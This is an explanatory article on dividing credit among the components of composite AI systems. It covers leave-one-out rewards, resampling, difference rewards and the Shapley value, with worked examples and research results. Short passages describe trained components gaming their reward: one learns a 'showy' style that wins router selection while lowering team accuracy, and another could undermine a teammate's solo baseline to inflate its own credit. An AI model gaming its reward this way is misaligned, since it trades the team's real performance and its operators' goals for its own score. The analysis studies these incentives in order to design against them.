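# Rewarding the components of an AI system by their marginal contribution: redundancy, complementarity and collusion

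## How credit is divided in a system of several AI components

Credit assignment in a composite AI system means deciding how much credit each component should receive for a result they produced together. A composite system carries out a task with several interacting parts, such as language models, search tools and routers, where a conventional system would use a single model. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of ways to tune such systems, notes that researchers often use "compound AI system", "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" interchangeably. A component is any part that someone trains or rewards separately; many papers call it an agent or a player. One common rule rewards each component by the amount the joint score would fall without it. This rule is simple and takes fairly little computation, but it gives surprising results when components duplicate each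 other or cannot work alone.

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example, a question-answering system with four components. Suppose a user asks which of two films came out first. A query rewriter splits the question into sub-questions, one for each release date. A retriever fetches Wikipedia passages for each sub-question. A selector outputs the ID numbers of the useful passages, and a generator writes the answer from them. The system's reward is the answer's F1 score, which measures how far its words overlap with those of a reference answer. Chen's team kept the retriever fixed and gave the same reward to each of the other three components, apart from small penalties for faults they could check immediately, such as half a point off when the rewriter produced more than four sub-questions.

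When the answer is wrong, the score is low, but the fault may lie in any of at least four places: the rewriter may have garbled the question, the retriever may have missed the right page, the selector may have discarded it, or the generator may have misread it. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained a similar chain of planner, selector and generator on one shared reward, and they point out that a single end-to-end objective does not reveal which stage is at fault. Errors also spread from one step to the next. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, a method for tuning composite systems, describe how one misread query leads to irrelevant search results, so that every later step works from bad inputs. The problem is worse in larger systems. The orchestrator that Moonshot AI trained for its Kimi K2.5 model can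 launch up to 100 subagents on a task, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Most research on credit in language models has studied which token or reasoning step of a single model deserves it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counted 56 core methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, and only four of them deal with several agents.

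Scores alone cannot determine how much credit each component deserves, however many are collected. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove this with two small systems. Each has two components, and each component outputs 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. One system always submits the output of component 1, and the other always submits the output of component 2. The score equals the submitted output, so both systems score 1 half the time, and their scores are statistically indistinguishable however long they run. But component 1 fully determines the score in the first system and has no effect on it in the second. Any formula that uses only the scores must give component 1 the same credit in both systems, so it must be wrong in at least one. Assigning credit correctly also requires information about what each component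 did, or how the system would have scored with a different set of components.

### The value function and the marginal contribution

Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how groups divide what they produce together, has a standard notation for the scores of different teams. Let N be the full set of components and S any subset of it. The value function v(S) is the score the system would reach if only the components in S took part. So v(N) is the score of the whole system, and v(∅) is a baseline, usually zero or the score of random guessing.

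Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) measured such values directly in *Compositional RL*. They fixed a task and a method of collaboration, such as a debate in which several models answer and then revise. They then ran the system with only the models in S and recorded its score. The value function therefore depends on the task and the method as well as the models, so a model that adds a great deal in a debate may add nothing in a system that uses a router.

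The marginal contribution of component i, also known as its leave-one-out value, is

v(N) − v(N without i),

the drop in the score when i alone is taken out. Feng and colleagues read a positive number as a sign that the model was contributing, a number near zero as a sign of redundancy, and a negative number as a sign of harm to that particular collaboration. Much of the appeal is cost. A team of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, and each value means running a whole multi-model system on a whole benchmark. Leave-one-out values need only n + 1 of those runs. For the largest pool in the study, eight models, that is 9 runs in place of 256.

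Scoring each component alone and rewarding it with v({i}) would take even less computation. Feng and colleagues compared these solo scores with leave-one-out values across five pools of models, twelve collaboration methods and twelve datasets. They grouped the methods into three families, which gave 15 combinations of pool and family. In 12 of these they found no statistically significant relationship, and in the other three the correlation was weak, at most 0.29. This may be partly because a strong model's leave-one-out value is near zero when the other models cover the same knowledge. But they also found, without relying on leave-one-out values, that training a model on its own correctness in one experiment raised its solo score on a multilingual benchmark by 6.2 points and lowered the whole system's score by 3.6.

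### Complements, substitutes and three small teams

A component's marginal contribution depends on who else is present. To see how, take two components i and j, and any group S that contains neither. Compare what i adds when j is there with what i adds when j is missing:

[v(S with i and j) − v(S with j)] − [v(S with i) − v(S)].

If the difference is positive, i and j are complements, meaning that each adds more value when the other is present. If it is negative, they are substitutes, or redundant components, and each adds less because the other already does some of the same work. Swapping i and j leaves the expression unchanged, so the relation is symmetric. The function v is supermodular if the difference is never negative for any pair and any group S, and submodular if it is never positive.

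Real systems contain both complements and substitutes. One of the five pipelines that Wu and colleagues tested has a component that drafts code, another that writes tests for it, and a third that uses the draft and the tests to produce the final program. The tests are useless without a draft to run them on, so the drafter and the tester are complements. When a router chooses among several general-purpose models that answer the same question, the models are mostly substitutes.

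Dividing credit is trivial if the difference is zero everywhere. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this is the only case in which one fixed number per component can add up to the value of every possible group, and each number is then the component's solo value. When components interact, any single number per component leaves out some information, and the rules for dividing credit differ in what they leave out.

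Three toy teams illustrate most of the problems. Each scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a team with no components scores 0.

| Team | When v = 1 | Leave-one-out payments | Total paid for an output of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | at least one of the two components is present | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Complementary pair | both components are present | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Two retrievers and a reasoner | the reasoner and at least one retriever are present | 0, 0 and 1 | 1 |

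In the duplicate pair, either component can do the whole job alone. Removing one doesn't lower the score, so v(N) − v(N without i) = 1 − 1 = 0 for both, and the rule pays them nothing even though the system scores perfectly. *MeClear* (2026), a paper on clearing harmful memories from long-running language-model agents, gives a short proof that every member of a group of two or more duplicates has a leave-one-out value of zero, because deleting one leaves at least one other in place. In that paper the duplicates are memories that each cause the same damage, so the zero values mean that none of them is blamed for it.

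The opposite case is a complementary pair, in which neither component achieves anything alone. Ben-Gal and Tong use such a pair as their example of interaction. Removing either component drops the score from 1 to 0, so each has a marginal contribution of 1, and the rule gives a total reward of 2 for an output of 1.

The team with two interchangeable retrievers and one reasoner combines redundancy and complementarity. Removing the reasoner lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the reasoner receives 1. Removing one retriever leaves the score unchanged because the other can replace it, so each retriever receives 0. These rewards add up to the team's output, but that doesn't show that the division is sensible, since the system needs at least one retriever and the retrievers together receive nothing. How two components interact also depends on which others are present. The two retrievers are substitutes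 when the reasoner is present, and have no interaction when it is absent, since neither can then achieve anything. A retriever and the reasoner are complements when the other retriever is absent, and have no interaction when it is present.

### Two meanings of "without this component"

The toy-team examples assume that the system can run with a component missing. In practice, someone has to define "missing", and there are two main ways to do so.

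Removal means deleting the component and running the rest. This suits a router, which picks one answer from several candidates and can still pick from the others if one is deleted. It suits a pipeline badly, because later components may depend on the deleted one. In the system that Chen and colleagues built, deleting the selector leaves the generator with no documents to read. An engineer could score the broken pipeline as zero, but then every component whose loss breaks the chain has a marginal contribution equal to the whole score, as in the complementary pair but with more components. Or the engineer could send all the retrieved documents straight to the generator, and the selector's contribution would then be its improvement over no selection. Both choices are reasonable, but they give different numbers for the same component. A related method replaces the component's action with a fixed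 default. When the resulting marginal contribution is used as a training reward, researchers call it a difference reward.

Resampling keeps the component but replaces its output with a fresh draw from its usual behaviour. The other components' outputs stay the same, except that any later stages run on the new output. The average score over many such draws serves as the team's score without that component. Ben-Gal and Tong call this retention and note that it works for every system, including pipelines that stop when an intermediate component is removed.

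One of their examples shows how far the two can diverge. A router submits component 1's answer with probability 0.8 and component 2's with probability 0.2, whatever the answers contain. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose also that component 1 gets the question right half the time. The table gives the expected score and component 1's contribution for each combination of right and wrong answers.

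| Component 1's answer | Component 2's answer | Expected score | Contribution by removal | Contribution by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

When both answers are right, removal gives component 1 no credit, because the router would have submitted component 2's right answer anyway. Resampling gives it 0.4, because its right answer scored better than its own average. Removal measures the value of having the component at all, while resampling measures whether this output was better than the component's usual one. Resampling contributions therefore average to zero over a component's own behaviour, however good the component is. This doesn't hurt training, but it makes resampling useless for deciding which components to pay for or keep.

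Both versions have practical problems. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that rerunning a workflow with something removed or replaced can change the context that later components see and therefore their responses, so the measured difference mixes the effect of the component's absence with knock-on changes and chance. Zhang makes the more basic point that each choice of reference action defines a different quantity. Two papers that both report a component's "credit" may therefore be measuring different things.

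### Learning signals and allocations

A credit number can do two quite different jobs, and many disagreements about the leave-one-out rule come from running them together.

When used as a learning signal, the number determines which of a component's outputs the training algorithm makes more likely. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, the component attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm raises the probability of attempts that earned more than the group's average and lowers that of the rest. Suppose the system scores 1, 0, 0 and 0 on four attempts. The average is 0.25, so the first attempt is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Now suppose the reward is the marginal contribution instead, and the system scores 0.6 on this question without the component. The rewards become 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, with an average of −0.35. Each attempt's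 difference from the average is unchanged, so the update is the same.

Feng and colleagues write the general case in one line. With R for the system's score on an attempt and b for the score without the component,

(R − b) − average of (R − b) = R − average of R.

Because the term b cancels, their training method skips the extra runs that would be needed to measure it. The method rewards the component with the plain team score and still follows its marginal contribution. The term cancels only if it is the same whichever attempt the component makes, so the method fails if the component can influence the score the team would get without it. In training algorithms that do not subtract a group average, the choice of constant can change how noisy the updates are, but not their average direction.

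Contribution scores can be used to allocate money, computing time or places in the system. An operator might pay outside suppliers by contribution, or drop the components that contribute least; Jiang and colleagues list the pruning of agents among the uses of contribution scores. For these purposes, the size of each payment matters, not only the gap between payments for success and failure. In the complementary pair, each component receives 1 when the team succeeds and 0 when it fails. If half a point is deducted from every payment, each component receives 0.5 after a success and owes 0.5 after a failure. The gap is still 1, so a training algorithm would learn the same thing as before. But the operator now pays a total of 1 for a success instead of 2, and a supplier owes half a point for a failure instead of nothing.

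Ben-Gal and Tong define training signals and allocation rules separately. A training signal can be any number, and the signals of different components need not add up to the score. An allocation rule divides the score into shares between 0 and 1 that sum to one. A rule can be suitable for dividing the score but not for training, or the reverse. Giving the whole score to whichever component the router selects balances the budget, but they prove that it trains each component to win selection, even at its teammates' expense, and so can steer training away from improving the team's score. In the complementary pair, the leave-one-out rule pays out twice what the team produced, which matters to whoever funds the payments but does not affect what the components learn.

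Researchers have defended four main rules for dividing the credit. The first credits each component with its marginal contribution to the full team. The Shapley value credits each component with its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the team could be assembled. The core is the set of all divisions of v(N) that give each subgroup at least what it could achieve alone. A shared reward gives every component the whole team score, regardless of what it contributed.

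## The case for paying each component its marginal contribution

Much of the case for marginal contributions comes from work at NASA in the late 1990s on systems run by many small learning programs, such as a network of routers or a fleet of planetary explorers. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) assumed that each program is good at raising its own reward and that the designer has a function G that scores the whole system. They asked which individual rewards would produce a high G if every program pursued only its own.

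Economists face a harder version of this problem, because people have their own goals and may hide them. A designer of learning programs can choose the programs' goals, so Wolpert and Tumer needed no rules to make the programs honest. They were looking for a learning signal, and the individual rewards did not have to add up to G.

### The difference reward

Write z for the actions of all the components together, and z₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except component i. The difference reward of component i is

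Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ),

where cᵢ is a default action that the designer fixes in advance. The second term is the score the team would get if i took the default and the others did exactly what they did.

The central argument takes two lines. Suppose i changes its action, turning z into z′, while the others keep theirs. The second term does not contain i's action, so it cancels:

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = G(z′) − G(z).

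Any change by i that raises its own reward therefore raises the team score by the same amount. The proof holds for any default, and whether the components are complements or substitutes. It also holds if the designer subtracts some other quantity that i's action cannot affect. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari) calls every reward of this form a difference utility. A shared reward is the special case in which the designer subtracts nothing.

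Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system "factored" if a change in any single component's behaviour raises that component's reward if and only if it raises G. Later papers usually call this alignment. Once no component in such a system can raise its reward alone, no single change can raise G either. A coordinated change by several components still might, so the team can settle well below its best score.

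### Signal and noise

A shared reward is perfectly aligned too, so alignment alone gives no reason to subtract anything. Wolpert and Tumer's second criterion is how easily a component can detect the effect of its own actions in its reward. Suppose 100 components each do a separate job, G is the sum of their results, and each result varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. If a component finds a way to improve its own result by 1, its shared reward also rises by 1, but the other 99 results make that reward fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 10, so the component would need many trials to notice the improvement. In the difference reward, the other 99 results appear in both terms and cancel.

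In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the two criteria with employee pay. Stock options align employees' interests with the company's, because employees gain when the company does. But options work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

They proposed two rewards that satisfy both criteria reasonably well. One is the difference reward itself, which they call the wonderful life utility after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. The other is the aristocrat utility. It subtracts the team's average score over the actions that i might have taken, with the others' actions held fixed:

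AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − E[G | z₋ᵢ].

This is the resampling version of the marginal contribution. Wolpert and Tumer show that, under some approximations, it has the best signal-to-noise ratio of any difference utility. However, the average depends on how often i currently takes each action. Once i starts learning from this reward, those frequencies change, and the reward no longer matches its behaviour. They call this a self-consistency problem and recommend a fixed default as a practical way around it.

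### The bar problem

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Each week, 168 simulated customers, each a separate learning program, choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors produces x·e^(−x/6) units of enjoyment, which peaks at six visitors and falls towards zero as more come. G is the total enjoyment over the seven nights. Six visitors every night would account for only 42 of the 168 customers, so the best plan is to put six people on each of six nights and send the other 132 on the seventh, which then produces almost no enjoyment.

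The experiment compared three rewards over 50 runs each. With an equal share, the customers who came on a given night split that night's enjoyment equally. With a shared reward, every customer received the total enjoyment for the week. With the difference reward, each customer received that total minus what it would have been had they stayed at home.

The difference reward and the shared reward both eventually reached the best possible score, but the shared reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In a second version, where only one night counted, the shared reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. The equal share did worst, and its results declined over time. At week 2,000 in a typical run of the first version, the average weekly score was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the shared reward and 3.25 with the equal share.

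The gap follows from the enjoyment formula. With equal shares, a customer on a crowded night earns almost nothing, and could earn 0.31 by joining a night that has six visitors. So customers keep moving until every night has about 24 visitors and hardly anyone enjoys it. With the difference reward, the same move would earn −0.03, because a seventh visitor slightly lowers that night's total, so the customer does better to stay on the crowded night and earn about zero.

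The difference reward produced the best behaviour while distributing less than a tenth of the group's output. Under the best plan, the group produces 13.2, and the reward gives 0.034 to each of the 36 customers on the good nights and practically nothing to the other 132, for a total of about 1.2. Equal shares, which distribute the whole output, produced the worst behaviour.

The bar problem makes the difference reward look easier to calculate than it usually is. A customer needs only the attendance on their own night, but in most composite AI systems someone has to run the system again or estimate what would have happened.

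### The choice of default

Every fixed default gives an aligned reward, but some defaults cancel more noise than others. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, compared three defaults in a bar problem with 60 customers, each of whom chose one to six nights to attend. The defaults were attending no nights, attending all seven, and an artificial "average" action that spread a customer's attendance evenly across the week. Over 20 runs, the average default did well however many nights the customers attended. The seven-night default did poorly when customers attended only a few nights, but matched the average default when they attended six. As the number of nights rose, performance fell slightly with the no-nights default and much more with the shared reward. A default works best when it is close to what the component usually does, because the subtraction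 then removes more of the variation that other components cause.

The most natural meaning of "without this component" need not give the best training signal. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated people choosing three of four music formats, where each person's satisfaction depends on their friends' choices and on prices. If each person's contribution is measured against a default of choosing no format, the reward is essentially the Groves mechanism, an economic rule that pays people their marginal contribution to the group. A search algorithm that used a default of choosing all four formats outperformed it by more than a factor of 100. An operator deciding whether to keep a supplier would still want to know the score without that supplier, even if a different default gives a better training signal.

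### Learned estimates of the missing term

Difference rewards require someone to know G for actions that the team did not take. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced this knowledge with a learned estimate. Their method, COMA, trains a single neural network, called a critic, to predict Q(s, u), the total future reward when the team takes the joint action u in situation s. Component i then learns from

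Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ) · Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions i could have taken, and πᵢ is the probability of each. This has the same form as the aristocrat utility. It avoids the self-consistency problem because COMA learns by policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The subtracted sum depends on i's habits, but not on the action i actually took, and its average effect on the update is zero.

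The team tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate controller for each unit. Over 35 training runs per method, COMA won on average 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of games in four scenarios. A version with the same kind of critic that subtracted one value for the whole situation, instead of a separate term for each unit, won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. The separate term seems to have helped in the last three scenarios, but the gap in the first is small enough to be chance.

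Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argued that COMA's critic is hard to learn because it trains partly on its own predictions, so its targets keep moving. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, applies the subtraction to the immediate reward at each step, using the exact reward function if the designer knows it and a learned copy otherwise. They tested it in two grid worlds, one where rovers spread out over landmarks and one where predators chase a prey. In the rover task, the exact version learned good behaviour at every team size. The learned version always beat COMA, but both fell short with more than three rovers. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than components that simply learned from the shared reward.

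The errors tended to be larger for actions that the team rarely took, and a difference reward depends on the predictions for those actions. The method's convergence proof also has a gap, because it assumes that i's action cannot affect the subtracted term. This is true in a single-step task, but in a longer task i's action can change later situations and therefore the later subtracted terms.

### Replaying a team of language models

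Language models make the problem harder in one way and easier in another. An action is now a whole message, so no one can list every alternative, as COMA does. But a conversation in text is easy to rewind. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, build their method, C3, on this fact:

1. Run the team once and record everything that each component reads and writes.
2. Go back to one message, and have the same component write several alternatives from exactly the same context.
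3. For each alternative, let the later components finish the task, several times if the budget allows, and average the scores.
4. Credit each alternative with its average minus the average of the other alternatives.

Suppose a planner writes two plans for a maths problem, and a solver attempts the problem four times with each. If the first plan leads to three right answers and the second to one, their averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so the credits are +0.5 and −0.5. Reusing each plan for four attempts also reduces the amount of text generated, since two plans and eight solutions come to 10 messages, while eight independent runs of the planner and solver take 16.

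Chen, Sun and colleagues prove that these credits are right on average if the record contains everything that could affect what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and routing decisions. Truly random parts can be redrawn, which adds noise but no bias. The guarantee no longer holds if there is a hidden influence, such as a website that changed in the meantime. Zhang proves that a hidden influence can make it impossible to tell from the logs whether an action helps or hurts, by constructing two situations with identical logs of text, actions and outcomes where the action helps in one and hurts in the other.

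To check the credits, the team compared them with a reference that reran each alternative 16 times. With four reruns each, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 would mean the same order. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. Two independent references correlated at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score this check allowed. But that chain had only two components. In a ten-component chain, two halves of the same data gave almost unrelated rankings of the first component's messages (a correlation of 0.01), mainly because different first messages led to nearly the same results, and partly because the noise had grown somewhat.

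The benefit of training with C3 depends on the setting. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, C3 raised a pair of small models to 82.8%, averaged over five training runs. A method that gave both components the same score reached 74.5%, and one with a critic reached 69.3%. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, C3 and the shared-score method tied at 93.4%. These tests limited answers to 512 tokens. In a separate experiment with a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3's average gain over the untrained pair was only 2.3 points, against 1.2 for the critic method.

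Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use the simpler removal version. A "thinker" writes some reasoning and a "solver" turns it into an answer. The thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score when the solver works alone. Removing the solver would leave no answer to score, so the solver instead receives a mixture of the pair's score and its own solo score. This method raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points over a shared reward for four base models. Results elsewhere were mixed. On AMC23, another competition set, one model rose from 42.5% to 52.5% while another fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used more computation than the shared reward, so the gains are hard to attribute to better credit alone.

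Removal and replay give different credit scores for the same message. Chen, Sun and colleagues show that, compared with replay, deleting a component shifts the credit of all its alternative messages at a given point by the same amount. The order of the alternatives stays the same, so the component can still learn which message was best. But the shift varies from point to point, so removal scores are unreliable for comparing credit between components.

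### Why the level of credit does not affect learning on average

Ben-Gal and Tong state the general principle behind all these methods. They call a training signal gradient-correct if the average update it produces for a component points in the direction that raises the team's score fastest. Their first lemma, baseline invariance, holds that subtracting any quantity b from the team score keeps the signal gradient-correct, as long as the average value of b does not vary with the component's own output.

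The proof uses the way policy gradients work. When a component produces output a, the algorithm multiplies the reward by ∇log π(a), the direction that makes a more likely. If b is the same for every output, its average contribution to the update is

Σ π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) = b · Σ ∇π(a) = b · ∇(Σ π(a)) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1, so raising some of them must lower others by the same total. A bonus or penalty that applies equally to all outputs therefore has no net effect on the probabilities.

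For a router that picks one of several answers, Ben-Gal and Tong derive the leave-one-out rule as a special case. Component i's reward is the actual score minus the score obtained when i's answer is deleted and the router chooses among the rest. The subtracted score depends only on the other components' answers, so the signal is gradient-correct. For this to hold, the router must make a fresh choice among the remaining answers. If an engineer instead rescales the original selection probabilities to add up to 1, i's answer may still influence them, at least for a router that sometimes picks at random to explore.

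The subtracted score can be a poor prediction of how the team would do without i and still give the right update on average, as long as the prediction doesn't use i's output. But if an operator paid i according to the same prediction, the payment would be off by the full error.

When contributions are measured by removing components, only a component's contribution to the full team is guaranteed to be gradient-correct. Measuring its contribution to a smaller group means comparing two systems that both lack some components, and neither is the system being trained. With resampling, a component's contribution to any group is gradient-correct, because the components outside the group are still present and the calculation averages over their usual behaviour.

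These results also show that the leave-one-out rule adds no incentive to contribute beyond that of a shared reward, contrary to a common argument for the rule. Li and colleagues write that a shared reward gives redundant components a "spurious positive update", while the leave-one-out rule gives them zero and so discourages free-riding. But their own theorem shows that the two signals have the same average gradient. Under a shared reward, a component that cannot affect the score gets positive updates for whichever outputs it happens to produce when the team succeeds, and over many attempts these cancel. The leave-one-out rule removes the noise in those updates, and Ben-Gal and Tong found faster learning in a nine-component test.

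### Paying only the component that was selected

The winner-take-all rule, which gives the whole score to the component that the router selects, changes the direction of learning. Ben-Gal and Tong compare it with the leave-one-out rule in their router example, where the router picks component 1 with probability 0.8. The last column of the table shows the score that component 1 displaces, which is the expected score that component 2 loses because it has to compete with component 1's answer.

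| Answers of components 1 and 2 | Expected team score | Winner-take-all pay to component 1 | Component 1's contribution by removal | Displaced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right, wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong, right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, winner-take-all gives component 1 a reward equal to its contribution plus the displaced score. When both answers are right, component 1 adds nothing but still receives 0.8 for being selected.

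The excess payment does not harm training with this router, because the router's choice does not depend on what the answers contain. Nothing component 1 writes can change the displaced score, which therefore acts as a baseline. The problem arises when the router chooses based on the answers' content. Suppose component 2 is right 80% of the time, and component 1 can write in either a plain or a showy style. Component 1 is right less often when it uses the showy style, but the router is more likely to choose its answer.

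| Style of component 1 | Chance of selection | Chance of being right | Component 1's pay | Component 2's pay | Team score | Team score minus score without component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| showy | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.44 | −0.36 |

Winner-take-all trains component 1 to be showy, because switching from plain to showy raises its reward from 0.25 to 0.36, even though the team's score falls from 0.65 to 0.44. The leave-one-out rule trains it to be plain. Under that rule, its reward is negative in both styles, because the team would do better with component 2 alone, but it is less negative when component 1 is plain.

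The general proof is that winner-take-all payments add up to the team score, so a change in component 1's pay must equal the change in the team's score minus the change in everyone else's pay. In the example, 0.11 = −0.21 + 0.32, where 0.32 is what component 2 lost. Ben-Gal and Tong prove the same identity for gradients, so the bias of winner-take-all is exactly the return that a component learns to take from its competitors. In eight small systems where they could compute every gradient exactly, winner-take-all always ended below a shared reward. They could not detect the bias statistically in their measurements on language models, so it may be small in practice.

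### What the guarantee requires

The leave-one-out rule can therefore give out total rewards far above or below the team's score without changing the average direction of learning. In the complementary pair, suppose component 1 succeeds with probability p and component 2 with probability q, so the team scores pq on average. The rewards add up to twice the team's score, but component 1's expected reward for succeeding is q, which is exactly the rate at which the team's average score rises with p. Halving that reward would slow component 1's learning without changing its direction.

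This holds for on-policy updates, in which the training data come from the components as they currently behave. If the algorithm reuses old runs, or the other components have changed since those runs, the signal follows the gradient for the team as it was during those runs. Many popular algorithms also rescale rewards or limit the size of updates, and the proof doesn't cover these steps.

The guarantee also requires that the component's output not affect the score it is compared with. Li and colleagues meet this condition by having the solver start again from the original question, without seeing the thinker's reasoning. If the solver kept notes from the first attempt, the thinker could raise its own reward by making the solver worse at working alone, which would lower the comparison score.

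## The case for the Shapley value

Leave-one-out payments can add up to more or less than the team produced, because each payment is based only on comparing the full team with the team missing that component. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also counts what each component would add to every smaller group, and its payments always add up to the team's score.

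### An average over every order of arrival

Imagine that the components join the team one at a time in a random order, and that each receives the amount by which the score rises when it joins. A component's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders. For a team of n components, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. They can arrive in |S|! orders, the components after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all.

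In the duplicate pair, whichever component arrives first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each receives 1/2. In the complementary pair, the second arrival completes the team and collects the whole point, so each again receives 1/2. The team with two retrievers and a reasoner has six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Retriever A | Retriever B | Reasoner |
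|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, reasoner | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, reasoner, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, reasoner | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, reasoner, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| reasoner, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reasoner, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

A retriever earns something only if it arrives after the reasoner and before the other retriever.

The duplicate pair and the complementary pair receive the same Shapley payments, although only the duplicate pair can safely lose a component. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a component's Shapley value whether it has a backup. Leave-one-out values do distinguish the pairs, giving each duplicate 0 and each complement 1.

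With two components, the Shapley value needs no extra runs. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a paper on training motion planners against simulated attackers, derives it from the team score and the two leave-one-out values, Lᵢ and Lⱼ:

φᵢ = ½ (v(N) + Lᵢ − Lⱼ).

This is the same as adding the same correction to both leave-one-out payments so that they sum to v(N). The correction is +1/2 for each duplicate and −1/2 for each complement.

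### The four axioms

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, for every possible value function with v(∅) = 0:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every group receive the same payment.
- Null player: a component that adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the team's score is the sum of two separate scores, each component's payment is the sum of what it would receive under each.

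*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 1975 version of this result. The central idea of that version is that any value function is a sum of basic games, in each of which a particular group earns a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In a basic game, the null-player axiom gives outsiders nothing, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total. Additivity then requires each player's shares from the basic games to be added together, so only one division is possible.

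The team with two retrievers breaks down into three basic games. In the first, retriever A and the reasoner earn 1 together, and in the second, retriever B and the reasoner do. In the third, all three together earn −1, which corrects the double counting when both retrievers are present. The reasoner's payment is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each retriever's is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as in the table.

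An equal split of the score fails only the null-player axiom. Leave-one-out payments satisfy symmetry, null player and additivity, and fail only efficiency, the requirement that payments add up to the score. The axiomatic case for the Shapley value over the leave-one-out rule therefore depends on whether efficiency is needed. It is needed when an operator divides fixed revenue among outside suppliers, but not in training.

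### Value that one deletion cannot reveal

The other main argument is that the Shapley value gives credit for overlapping work. An operator who removed every component with a leave-one-out value of zero would remove both members of the duplicate pair and have nothing left. The operator can tell from their Shapley values of 1/2 that the work is valuable, but not that one of the two could be removed.

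The same problem arises when a single model makes several attempts at a question. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) treats each attempt as a player and values a set of attempts by how many different correct lines of reasoning it covers. If two attempts follow the same line, deleting either one leaves the coverage unchanged, so the leave-one-out rule gives both zero. The Shapley value divides the credit for that line equally among the attempts that followed it, so it can be computed here without adding up all the orders.

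*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trains teams of language models on an auditing task with a Shapley credit that splits the credit for a shared finding and penalizes only the author of a wrong claim. Suppose a correct finding adds 1 point to the team's score and a wrong claim subtracts 0.5. If two members report the same finding and the second also makes a wrong claim, the team scores 0.5. The Shapley value gives 0.5 to the first member and 0 to the second, because the penalty cancels the second member's half of the credit for the finding. The leave-one-out rule would give them 0 and −0.5, so the first member would get no credit for correct work.

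### Estimating the average

An exact calculation needs the score of every possible group of components, and twenty components already form more than a million groups. Researchers usually take a sample instead. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, recommend drawing M random orders, adding the components one at a time in each, and averaging the change in score when each component is added. This takes roughly M × n runs for n components. Ten orders of eight components need at most 72 runs, because all the orders share the empty and full groups, which need to be scored only once.

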